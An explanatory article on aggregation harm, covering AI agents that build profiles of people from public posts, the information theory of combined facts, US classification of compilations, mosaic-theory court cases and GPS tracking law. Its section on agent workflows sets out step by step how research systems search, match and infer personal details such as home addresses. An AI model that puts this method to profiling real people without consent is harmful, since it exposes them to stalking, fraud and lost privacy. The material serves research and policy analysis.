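# How AI agents turn individually harmless observations into sensitive intelligence

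## How harmless facts become sensitive when combined

Aggregation means combining separate facts to draw conclusions from them. Suppose a student runs a social media account under a false name. She posts a screenshot of an e-mail in which a computer security conference accepts her first paper, with the identifying details blacked out. In another post she praises the food near her campus, and the platform shows the city she is posting from. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and universities. Anyone who combines these facts can find her name by searching the list for a first author from that university. If the list has several such authors, the searcher needs another fact to tell which one she is. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain what AI can do with public posts.

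The problem is much older than AI. US officials who classify documents, judges who decide what counts as a search and researchers who study supposedly anonymous data have all had to deal with it. Most people were protected mainly because finding and combining scattered public facts about them took effort, and nobody would pay an investigator to do it. US lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents are weakening it. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as web search and keeping notes as it goes.

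An observation is one recorded fact about a person, place or event, such as a photograph, a map label, a logged run or the city shown beside the student's post about food. Auxiliary information is what the person or system combining the observations already knows or can look up elsewhere. In the student's case, it is the fact that the city has only one university. Aggregation harm is harm that becomes possible only when observations are combined.

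Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces the legal scholar Daniel Solove's definition of aggregation, which covers only information about a person. He writes that the whole becomes greater than the parts, because combining the pieces can reveal facts that the person did not expect. A military base has no privacy in Solove's sense, but combining facts about it can also reveal more than each fact does separately.

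Sensitive capability is the power to do something potentially harmful with the combined result, such as finding a person or predicting movements. The same power also has good uses. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how journalists at BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations team, used agents to fetch and analyse Russian social media posts for an investigation of a nationalist vigilante movement. The team might not otherwise have had time for this work. Someone hunting a dissident could follow much the same steps.

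### Three ways to learn something new

Much of identifying someone consists of ruling out the people each known fact does not fit. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such facts: someone lives in Texas, gave *Twilight* five stars, and never capitalizes sentences. Millions of people live in Texas, but if each fact fits half the remaining candidates, twenty-nine facts are enough to narrow 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, to one. Facts that tend to go together narrow the candidates more slowly. Others rule out far more than half, which is how the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney could single out most Americans by ZIP code, birth date and sex.

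Observations spread over time can also form a pattern. One logged run shows where someone was on a particular morning, but forty give a good idea of where that person will be next Tuesday. Chen and colleagues associate such routines with stalking and targeted fraud. Dates can also be revealing without a routine. In the experiment by Paleka and colleagues, an agent writing about a consenting volunteer noted that the volunteer's current relationship might go back to 2017, and that a relationship with a former partner had lasted from 2017 to 2019. Neither date range is scandalous by itself, but the volunteer confirmed that the overlap exposed an infidelity "I thought was well hidden".

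Finally, an agent can infer a fact that no source states. Another volunteer's e-mail domain encoded his street and house number as an abbreviation and a number, which mean little until someone compares them with the street names of a particular village. The agent worked out his home address from the domain. He said he did not think the address was recorded anywhere on the internet.

Chen and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which all the clues are in a single post. The writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", mentions what looks like a bra size and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The clues point to a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne, a city known for that traffic manoeuvre. This kind of inference relies heavily on background information and can easily go wrong, since people also rewatch old series. Chen and colleagues distinguish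 this example from the student's case because one text contains all the clues. The distinction seems less sharp than that, because combining three clues from one post takes the same reasoning as combining clues from three posts, though the author of a single post has a better chance of noticing what the clues reveal together.

### Two facts that settle a secret only together

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, gives an exact way to state the extreme case. The mutual information between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If learning a fact doesn't change the odds on a secret, the mutual information between them is zero.

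Anna and Ben share a flat. Each week, one coin toss decides whether Anna's shift, A, is days or nights, and a separate toss decides Ben's shift, B. The secret, S, is whether the flat is empty during one of the shifts. The four combinations of A and B are equally likely.

| Anna's shift (A) | Ben's shift (B) | The flat (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | Empty during a shift |
| Day | Night | Somebody always home |
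| Night | Day | Somebody always home |
| Night | Night | Empty during a shift |

A burglar who knows neither Anna's shift nor Ben's would put the chance that the flat is empty at 50 per cent. If he learns only that Anna works nights, two possibilities remain, and the flat is empty in one of them, so the chance is still 50 per cent. The same is true if he learns only Ben's shift. If he learns both, he can tell whether the flat is empty.

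Write H(S) for the uncertainty about the secret, and H(S|A) for what is left of it after learning A. Then:

- I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(S;B) = H(S) − H(S|B) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(S;A,B) = H(S) − H(S|A,B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

So I(S;A,B) is greater than I(S;A) + I(S;B). Two facts worth nothing separately are worth a full bit together.

Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, illustrate the same effect with two coins. They call information synergistic when it is available only from the sources combined, unique when it comes from one source but not the other, and redundant when either source provides it. Engineers know the coin example as the XOR gate, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats as the canonical example of synergy. Cryptographers create this effect deliberately in secret sharing, where they distribute pieces of a secret so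 that only certain groups of holders can recover it together.

A test for aggregation harm that looked only for synergy, where facts reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone, would miss the most common way of identifying someone. Take a village of 1,024 people and ten yes-or-no facts, each of which cuts the remaining list exactly in half. Each fact gives one bit of information about who someone is, and all ten give ten bits, so there is no synergy. After nine facts the searcher still has two candidates, and after the tenth he has a name. The harm comes from crossing that threshold, and every fact contributed equally to reaching it. The student's case is closer to this than to the case of the flat, because the acceptance e-mail alone had already narrowed the field to people with papers at one conference.

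### Harmless to whom?

Suppose a neighbour already knows that Ben works days, and Anna mentions online that she is on nights this week. A stranger learns zero bits about the flat from her remark, but the neighbour learns one bit, which is all there is to know. In symbols, I(S;A) = 0 but I(S;A|B) = 1. The remark is the same in both cases, so nobody can establish that it is harmless by examining it alone. Whether a fact is harmless depends on what its readers already know or can find out.

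The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, addressed this risk in its 2013 instructions on publishing government data. It used the term "mosaic effect" for cases where a dataset poses no risk in isolation but could pose one when combined with other available information. OMB told agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before disclosing anything potentially sensitive, according to the text reproduced by InterPARES Trust, an archives research project. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) has since replaced those instructions. Read strictly, the 2013 duty was impossible to fulfil, because no agency can list everything that is already public, and a safe dataset may stop being safe when someone else later publishes a different one.

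A version of this problem arises in computer security, where it concerns permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) discusses whether a user who is allowed to open each of several files should also be allowed to see the result of combining them. This is harder to decide with an agent, because it discovers sources as it works and nobody might know in advance which files the answer will draw on. The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case.

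### What an agent does, step by step

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that works in a loop, reasoning about its goal, taking a step and checking the result until it has finished. For aggregation, the loop has six steps, and IcebergExplorer, which Chen and colleagues built to measure how exposed people are, goes through all of them.

1. Search. The agent starts from a full name and an employer or university and writes queries. It scores each result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens only the promising pages.
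2. Extract. It boils each page down to the passages about the target, along with images and links. From photographs it also transcribes text in the background.
3. Match. It estimates whether the material concerns the right person and drops whatever falls below a threshold.
4. Infer. It draws conclusions from several sources that no single source contains.
5. Record. It adds a fact to its notes, replaces an old one with something newer or more detailed, or deletes one that new evidence contradicts.
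6. Search again. It reviews the notes for gaps and writes new queries. A computer science degree, for instance, suggests looking for an account on GitHub, where programmers share code.

The order varies between systems, and in IcebergExplorer the inferences of one round feed into the notes of the next. This repetition is useful. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, found that asking a model to profile somebody from all their posts at once works poorly, because people disclose personal details indirectly, contradict themselves and mostly write about other things. Their system, AutoProfiler, borrows its division of labour from criminal profiling. One agent plans, another retrieves posts in batches of ten, another extracts personal details, and the last reconciles them. The system records every conclusion in its notes with the evidence and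 a confidence score from 1 to 5.

Matching errors probably do the most damage. Once an agent has mistakenly recorded a namesake's job, it searches for the namesake's colleagues next. Chen and colleagues guard against this error by giving the model the original name and affiliation again at every step. Lermen and colleagues assign a confidence level to each proposed match so that their system can abstain when confidence is low.

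Agents can also keep notes after a task ends. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigating with public sources, describes a system from Tsinghua that stores records of people and their relationships between sessions. An observation from March can then be combined with one from October. The system's developers reported no measurements of how accurate those records are.

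Computers could do some of this long before language models. Search engines found pages by keyword, and programs matched one neat table against another, such as two sets of film ratings. But a paid analyst had to read free text, judge whether two accounts belonged to the same individual, draw the inference and decide where to look next. Lermen and colleagues point out that people kept such effort for high-value targets. In GIJN's *How to Track Down People Who Don't Want to Be Found*, Shaya Laughlin of OCCRP, an organisation of investigative journalists, describes how its research staff routinely build dossiers from an old phone number, a name or a face in the background of a photo.

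Sarah Cammarata, a corporate intelligence analyst, says in *The AI Spy*, in Communications of the ACM, that collecting data can take days or weeks. She hopes AI will take over the collecting and free analysts to interrogate the data, which she thinks is only as powerful as the analysis that comes with it. That split already looks dated, because agents now do a good part of the analysis too. Her warning that a plausible result can be false, and that somebody has to check it two or three times, holds up better. The system built by Lermen and colleagues uses signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and they do not credit the models with superhuman insight. The system is faster, taking minutes of computing to do what could take a person hours.

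### Theft, publication and aggregation

If someone breaks into the student's mailbox and reads the acceptance letter, the wrong is the unauthorized access, which a better password might have prevented. If a clinic puts a patient's diagnosis on its website, it has published a single sensitive fact and can take it down. Aggregation can reveal sensitive information even when every access is permitted and each fact is harmless by itself. Hiding either shift would be enough to protect Anna and Ben's flat, but neither of them has an obvious reason to hide one, and neither knows which shift the burglar has already learned.

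Solove's taxonomy of privacy problems separates the collection of information from its processing. As his blog at TeachPrivacy explains, surveillance and interrogation are forms of collection, whereas aggregation is a form of processing, which people do with data they already hold. Lahjouji and Colaco make a similar distinction for AI agents that answer questions about private data. An agent may state something sensitive outright, give one answer from which the listener can deduce it, or give several answers, each within the rules, that together disclose what none discloses alone. They call this last outcome compositional leakage, and they judge that controls on single steps do least to address it.

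People can dislike an aggregated profile without agreeing that anyone did wrong in compiling it. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive various discoveries would be, and the participants rated aggregated profiles as clearly worse than inferences from a single source. But when asked whether digging through public information violates privacy at all, they gave answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Real cases can also involve both theft and aggregation, as when a thief uses a stolen customer list as auxiliary information and combines it with public posts.

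## When the US government keeps harmless facts secret because they could be combined

US officials may classify a collection of documents, which they call a compilation, even if every document in it is unclassified. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how officials classify, protect and declassify national security information. Section 1.7(e) lets them classify a compilation if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards for classification and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

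Under the usual standards, the government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information or had a hand in producing it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. An authorized official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubts about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

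Suppose a navy supply office records that a ship will load ninety days of food on Tuesday, and the harbour office lists the ship's berth as free from Wednesday. Neither record mentions a departure, but together they suggest that a long voyage starts on Tuesday night. An official could classify a file containing both records. An alphabetical list of the navy's ships wouldn't qualify, because it reveals no new relationship between them. The rule also doesn't cover a shopkeeper's photographs of the harbour, because the government neither owns nor controls them.

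The order was still in effect in August 2026, when the Air Force asked vendors for software to manage classification under it, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. A president could replace it without asking Congress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) notes that US classification rests almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

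### Classify the collection, or its parts?

Arvin Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued that officials should not classify a collection just because its unclassified parts reveal something when combined. Quist was a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee and wrote the analysis for the Department of Energy, which guards US nuclear secrets. He defined a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material from many sources in one document. NASA's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), is looser and covers any aggregate of existing unclassified items.

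Quist's main question was what the compiler had contributed. His examples of compilations with no added substance are a township map showing who owns each plot, a table of road distances between a state's cities, and a list of an agency's report titles copied from a public catalogue. A clerk could produce any of these, and they save the reader time but add no information to the sources. Quist thought they should stay unclassified if all their parts were.

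A compiler adds "substantive value" when the compiling takes expertise. Quist's example is the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, for which experts had to choose which measurements to trust. Another is a review article that comments on the reliability of earlier results. If the expert's contribution is sensitive, or becomes sensitive when combined with the older material, officials can classify the result under the ordinary rules. Quist also quotes Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that treats completeness as a possible form of added value, and knowing that a list is complete can be more useful than knowing any one entry on it.

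Quist's main argument starts from the Department of Energy's principle that nobody may divide a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. He compares the secret to a picture cut into a jigsaw puzzle. At least one key piece must stay classified, or anyone who collects the pieces can see the picture. So if unclassified pieces reveal a secret, at least one of them should have been classified, and the remedy is to classify it. Classifying only a sheet of paper that lists both Anna's and Ben's shifts wouldn't stop the burglar from learning each shift separately.

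The Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, applied this reasoning to shipping records in 1959. Records that each showed a quantity of material too small to matter could together show how much a programme was using. The commission told its staff to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

Quist also offered a weaker argument from arithmetic. He reasoned that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. But this assumes that damage adds up item by item, and the two shifts show that it need not. His jigsaw argument avoids this problem, but it makes deciding about a single piece hard, because by Quist's own standard the official must assume a reader who is an expert in the field and knows every related fact that the government has already released. Few real spies fitted that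 description in 1991, but an AI agent with a search engine comes closer.

The Pentagon disagreed with Quist. Its regulation at the time normally left compilations of unclassified items unclassified, but allowed exceptions where the combination provided an "added factor". Quist suspected that the Pentagon had created its own need for exceptions. Its staff marked the classification of every paragraph separately, so they could easily overlook what two paragraphs revealed together, and then needed a theory of compilations to correct the result. He admitted that this was an oversimplification. He also recalled that in 1956 a committee of retired senior officers, led by former assistant secretary of defense Charles Coolidge, had criticized the practice as an attempt "to do the impossible".

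The current order is closer to Quist's position than it first appears. He always accepted that officials could classify a fact because of its association with another fact, and the order's phrase "an additional association or relationship" expresses nearly the same idea. They still differ on whether to protect the collection or the pieces. Protecting the collection lets people who need the pieces share them, but it fails more easily because an adversary who gets the pieces separately doesn't need the collection.

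Quist also considered whether to keep information secret so that an adversary would have to do the work of producing it. Officials already classified some scientific data for this reason, and he mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of fifteen person-years of effort. He refused to extend the reasoning to compilations that took only clerical labour. Classifying those would amount to an official version of practical obscurity, and AI agents weaken the case for it further because they can do the clerical work. They can also supply some of the judgement about which sources to trust, which makes clerical and expert compilations harder to tell apart than they were in 1991.

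### Five hundred missile silos and a telephone directory

Quist cites a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. If the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, what is the classification of 23 locations, or of 498 or 499? The rules did not cover these cases. Quist's method would require officials to classify enough individual locations that nobody could assemble the full set. That works for documents in a safe, but less well for silos that people can see from a public road.

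Researchers working on secure databases in the 1980s used a similar example, the telephone directory of an intelligence agency. Giving a caller one employee's number does little harm, but the complete directory is sensitive because it shows how many people work at the agency and how it divides them into offices. A database can limit each caller to fifty numbers, but ten callers who cooperate can still collect five hundred.

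These cases differ from the navy ship, where two particular records fit together. Here, each silo or telephone number matters about as much as any other. In the village of 1,024 people, harm became possible at a definite point, when the tenth fact reduced a short list to one name. A directory has no such point, so any limit on it will be somewhat arbitrary. It is also debatable whether a headcount is an "association or relationship". The Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 bulletin listed associations and quantities as separate ways for a collection to reveal a secret.

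The same difficulty arises with collections of secrets. US classification has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for increasing degrees of damage. Quist tried assigning them damage scores of 1, 100 and 10,000 per item. On that scale, a hundred different Confidential items would do as much damage as one Secret item:

100 × 1 = 100

Quist thought it sound in principle to classify a hundred Confidential items together as Secret, but he recommended against doing it. Someone cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with sixty such items and another with fifty, and would then know Secret information without having broken any rule. He asked whether the security department should then upgrade the reader's clearance or reprimand whoever had supplied the second report.

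### From data volume to language models

In a dozen instructions dated 21 July 2008, the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, told staff updating the Navy's classification guides to consider classification by compilation because of the large volume of data on Navy networks and websites. The guides tell staff what to classify on each topic. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instructions, objected that decisions to classify by compilation are even more subjective than ordinary classification and so are open to misuse.

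The number of records alone is a poor test of whether combining them would reveal something sensitive. A million weather readings may reveal nothing of military interest, while two harbour records may reveal a sailing date. But the more records there are, the more likely it is that some can be combined to reveal something sensitive, and the less likely that any official has noticed.

By February 2024, people were also worried about language models. At a symposium, an audience member asked Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who then led the Pentagon's generative AI task force, Task Force Lima, about models that unintentionally reveal classified information by combining unclassified data. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that people had probably already asked him this five times that day. He could not officially say whether it was a problem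 yet, but he could theorize "pretty confidently" that it was possible, since people had combined unclassified facts this way before generative AI, and the models added speed and access to a vast amount of information.

Lugo's main example was operational security, the military practice of not giving away plans through small details. Once several such details are combined, he said, "you actually know where a particular unit is going to be". Maintenance manuals could contribute too. He also doubted whether anyone could trust a model's output when it appeared to reveal a secret. This is a problem for officials who classify information, because they have to know whether a conclusion is true before describing the damage that its disclosure would do. Checking it may require someone with access to the real secret, and a confirmation would itself be sensitive. Lugo's team was preparing a classification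 guide for language models and helping a group draft one for the whole government.

*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) describes how an adversary might also use the models to guess the blacked-out words in documents that the government deliberately releases. Adam Klein formerly chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that oversees counterterrorism programmes. The text around a blacked-out passage remains visible, and the passage's length roughly shows how many characters are hidden. An adversary could train a model on leaked files, stolen documents and earlier releases. The best material would be pairs of versions of the same document, one released with many redactions and a later one with fewer, because they show how officials choose what to hide.

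Klein expected most of the guesses to be wrong, but an analyst could discard those and follow up the few good ones. He argues from how the models work and reports no experiment showing how often they would succeed. One of his remedies is a Canadian practice of replacing a secret passage with a short description in square brackets, which hides the passage's length. Readers then no longer see the original document, and the method does not help with historical records. He called responding with a dramatic cut in transparency "deeply misguided" because the public's trust in intelligence agencies depends on what they disclose.

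### What the courts have accepted

Disputes over compilations have reached US courts mainly through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue an agency that refuses. The Act exempts properly classified records. An agency that relies on this exemption submits sworn statements. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, the agency will probably win if its statements are plausible and reasonably specific, unless other evidence contradicts them or suggests bad faith. Under the 2009 order, an agency may classify a record even after someone has requested it, if the agency has not properly released the record before and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision.

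Quist reviews four cases in which judges took different views. For years the Pentagon had published unclassified indexes to its research reports. It then began to classify the indexes because the titles together revealed the direction of military research. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a district court ordered it to release every unclassified entry, and the Pentagon gave up and released the whole document. The court never decided whether a collection of unclassified titles could be secret.

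In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), an appeals court accepted that the government could keep harmless facts secret because they could be combined. But it sent the dispute over the research bulletins back to the lower court with several questions, including how many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in a public library. That question was sensible because the government gains little by withholding a collection whose parts are already public. The lower court still denied the request for the bulletins.

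*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) concerned a list of policy memoranda written for the president since January 1969. The council argued that even the unclassified titles, taken together, would show foreign analysts which issues worried the United States and how its government reacted to events. The court let the council withhold the list. The order of the titles seems to have mattered, since the judge left open a later request for unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist took this as support for his own rule because, in his view, the compiler had contributed something substantive by adding dates and putting the titles in order.

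In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter had requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation said that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The district court saw little point in protecting the full set, since different people could each request one unit's ratings. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and stopped supplying the ratings. The appeals court sided with the Army, but by then even a single unit's ratings were Confidential. The Army had changed its regulation right after first refusing the reporter, in effect taking Quist's advice to classify the pieces.

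In all four cases the government held the whole collection, and a judge could at least have looked at it. The mosaic theory of secrecy goes further. It lets the government withhold one harmless fact because an adversary could combine it with others, including facts that the adversary obtained elsewhere. (The mosaic theory of searches, which shares the name, is about when prolonged observation by the police becomes a search.)

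The mosaic image comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the interception of their messages by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications. The government invoked its privilege to keep state secrets out of court and refused to confirm whether it had intercepted any particular plaintiff's messages. The appeals court upheld the refusal. It described modern intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger affairs, because analysts could fit thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces together. Answers about many plaintiffs would show whom the agency was listening to and perhaps how, even if each answer seemed trivial by itself.

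The Supreme Court endorsed similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had asked for the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. A 1947 law made the head of the CIA responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and the Court held that the researchers counted as sources. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, since an observer could use them to work out who the researchers were. For example, a university's name combined with the subject of the research and a date might leave only one or two plausible professors.

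The claim was much broader in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the government detained hundreds of people, most of them on immigration charges. Civil liberties groups requested the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, the dates and places of arrest, and the reasons for detention. A district judge ordered the government to release the names. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington reversed that order by two votes to one. It relied on an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings, so the government did not have to show that the names were classified. The majority accepted that a complete list would let terrorist groups work out which of their members the government had caught, which it had missed and where the investigation was going.

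Judge David Tatel dissented. He agreed that courts should defer to the government on national security, but thought his colleagues were filling gaps in the government's argument. Detainees could contact relatives and lawyers, so a terrorist group could presumably find out that one of its members was in custody. The government had not properly explained how much more the list would reveal, or why the same reasoning covered people with no connection to terrorism. Tatel would have sent the case back so the government could justify secrecy for each detainee or for sensible categories of detainees.

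The majority had a point about completeness, which the nuclear regulators also recognized. A group that knows of three arrests cannot tell whether there were only three or as many as thirty. But this is a stronger reason to withhold the full list than to withhold each name on it, and Tatel's categories would have been a way to separate the two.

### An argument that fits any fact

The best-known criticism of this line of cases is David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. Pozen accepted that adversaries combine facts, but he objected to how agencies had used the theory, particularly after 2001. They could apply it to almost any record, since almost any fact might be useful when combined with another, and a requester had no way to prove them wrong. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

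Any harmless fact could reveal a secret if combined with the right second fact. Suppose a traitor has told a foreign government that a submarine will sail on Saturday if its naval base serves fish on Friday, and otherwise on Sunday. The canteen menu then reveals the sailing date. So if an agency only has to show that a dangerous combination is possible, it can justify keeping any fact secret. A test that limits secrecy would require the agency to show that the combination is likely, using some evidence of what the adversary already knows.

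The government replies that outsiders cannot judge whether a fact is harmless. Quist quotes *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a former CIA officer's writings, in which the court observed that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view. Neither a requester nor a judge knows what a foreign intelligence service has already collected. If the agency explained which missing fact it was worried about, it might reveal that fact too.

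This is a good reason not to argue such cases entirely in public. It is a much weaker reason to demand no evidence, since a judge can inspect the records in private and could receive an explanation the same way. Officials know more than the requester about what foreign services have collected, but they too are partly guessing. The order's requirement that an official identify or describe the damage seems useful here, because it calls for a specific claim, such as "this university's name and the dates of the grant identify the researcher," rather than "an adversary might combine this with something."

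The Pentagon has also sought power to withhold records without classifying them. In June 2026 it sent Congress a draft law, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, about controlled unclassified information. This is the government's label for material that needs careful handling but isn't classified. The draft would let the secretary of defense withhold such information if it would reveal vulnerabilities that would probably lead to significant disruption or damage if exploited. The secretary would also have to find that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the harm, and to put the reasons in writing. State and local governments that received the information could not release it either, even if their own laws required them to.

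EPIC (2026), a US privacy organization, joined a coalition that urged Congress to reject the proposal as a way to hide more unclassified information. The Federation of American Scientists had found similar requests in every year from 2015 to 2021, and Congress had refused every one it had decided by then. The 2026 draft does not mention aggregation. Read strictly, it would not cover a harmless piece of a mosaic, because such a piece reveals no vulnerability by itself. But given how the courts treated the detainees' names, an agency might well persuade a judge to read it more broadly.

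### Someone has to see the whole collection

The rule on compilations works only if a reviewer sees the whole collection before any of it is released and knows what is already public. The Army could plausibly promise this for 168 units, whose ratings it kept itself, but it is harder to imagine for the whole government. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, along with 49 million derivative ones, in which staff carry an earlier decision over into a new document. Those are the latest figures, because the oversight office has since stopped publishing totals that it considered unreliable. Agencies also disagree, and the CIA may overrule the State Department's decision to clear a document.

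The Pentagon hopes AI will help. In a memorandum of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. In November, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing records, discussed a briefing on ACME, according to its blog post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*.

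A single reference would let a reviewer check what other offices had decided about related facts, which is difficult when hundreds of officials keep their own guides. But ACME would itself be a very revealing compilation, because it would bring together the decisions of the entire Pentagon. The guides in which Quist found the Department of Energy's rule were themselves classified or restricted.

Faster review also creates a risk. In its notice to vendors, the Air Force mentioned a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. If software helps to clear it, more fragments will reach the public sooner, and Lawrence notes that an adversary can infer sensitive information from piecemeal releases. A tool that checks each page correctly could still miss what the pages reveal together, a flaw Quist also saw in the Pentagon's paragraph markings. Anyone who reviews an AI agent's work one step at a time,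 without looking at the combined output, could miss it too.

ACME's record of official decisions also wouldn't show what an adversary already holds. Klein proposed that agencies test a planned release by having their own models try to infer secrets from it, together with earlier releases and whatever else a foreign intelligence service probably has. This is probably the most practical substitute for the all-knowing reviewer that the rule assumes. The agency would still have to guess which stolen documents to include, and next year's models may infer secrets that this year's models miss. By then it will usually be too late to withdraw the release. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency may reclassify information it has declassified and released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

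## When watching someone in public becomes a search: from GPS trackers to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Police who want to search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only after finding probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. But if what the police do doesn't count as a search, they need neither a warrant nor a reason. Defendants therefore often argue that it was a search, because a court may suppress evidence from an illegal search, which keeps it out of the trial.

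For a long time, judges decided whether a search had occurred by looking for physical intrusion on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Since then, judges have mainly asked whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

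Travel on public roads fell outside this protection. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper hidden in a drum of chloroform to follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone along the road could have seen the car pass. The defendant objected that the same reasoning would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that it could consider different principles if such dragnet practices ever occurred.

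The *Knotts* rule applies to each observation separately. If seeing a car at one junction isn't a search, seeing it at the next isn't one either, and nor is a month of such sightings. Quist used the same reasoning for unclassified documents when he added up the zero damage from each and got zero. According to the mosaic theory of searches, however, many acts of observation can together be a search even though no single one is.

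### A month of GPS tracking

Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, who ran a nightclub in Washington, of dealing cocaine. They got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep, but attached it a day after the warrant had expired, and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply. The tracker recorded more than 2,000 pages of location data over 28 days, which prosecutors used to connect Jones to a house full of drugs and cash. Because the warrant did not cover the installation, the government relied on *Knotts* to argue that it had never needed one.

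The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), which carries the name of Jones's co-defendant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned, first, that Jones had not really exposed a month of movements to anybody. A passer-by might see one trip, but no stranger would see them all. Suppose a stranger has a one-in-ten chance of noticing where the Jeep goes on any given day, and that the days are independent. The chance of noticing all 28 days is then:

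(1/10)²⁸ = 10⁻²⁸

Ginsburg also reasoned that the whole month of movements revealed things that single trips did not, including what Jones did repeatedly and what he never did. In his example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. He supported the point with *CIA v. Sims*, the MKULTRA case, in which the government had used the same argument to protect its own secrets.

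The argument from exposure is too broad. Detectives who followed Jones in person for 28 days would also have learned what no stranger could, and courts had not treated that as a search. Ginsburg left the question open, since police can rarely follow someone for that long. The argument from patterns fits the problem better, but it doesn't require a month of surveillance. Two visits are enough in the gynaecologist example, as two shifts were for the burglar.

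When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the government had carried out a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on the physical act of attaching a device to the car to gather information, so the 28 days of tracking were irrelevant. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, considered the attachment trivial and based his conclusion on the length of the tracking. He accepted short-term monitoring on public streets and did not say exactly when it becomes a search, but he was sure that four weeks was too long. His reasoning applied the idea of practical obscurity to people's movements. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following someone for weeks took a large team.

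Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but went further than Alito in a separate concurrence. She wrote that even brief tracking could record a trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. She also asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and aggregate their movements. Five justices (Sotomayor, Alito and the three who joined him) thought that a month of GPS tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, but no majority opinion held this.

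### Phone records and aeroplanes

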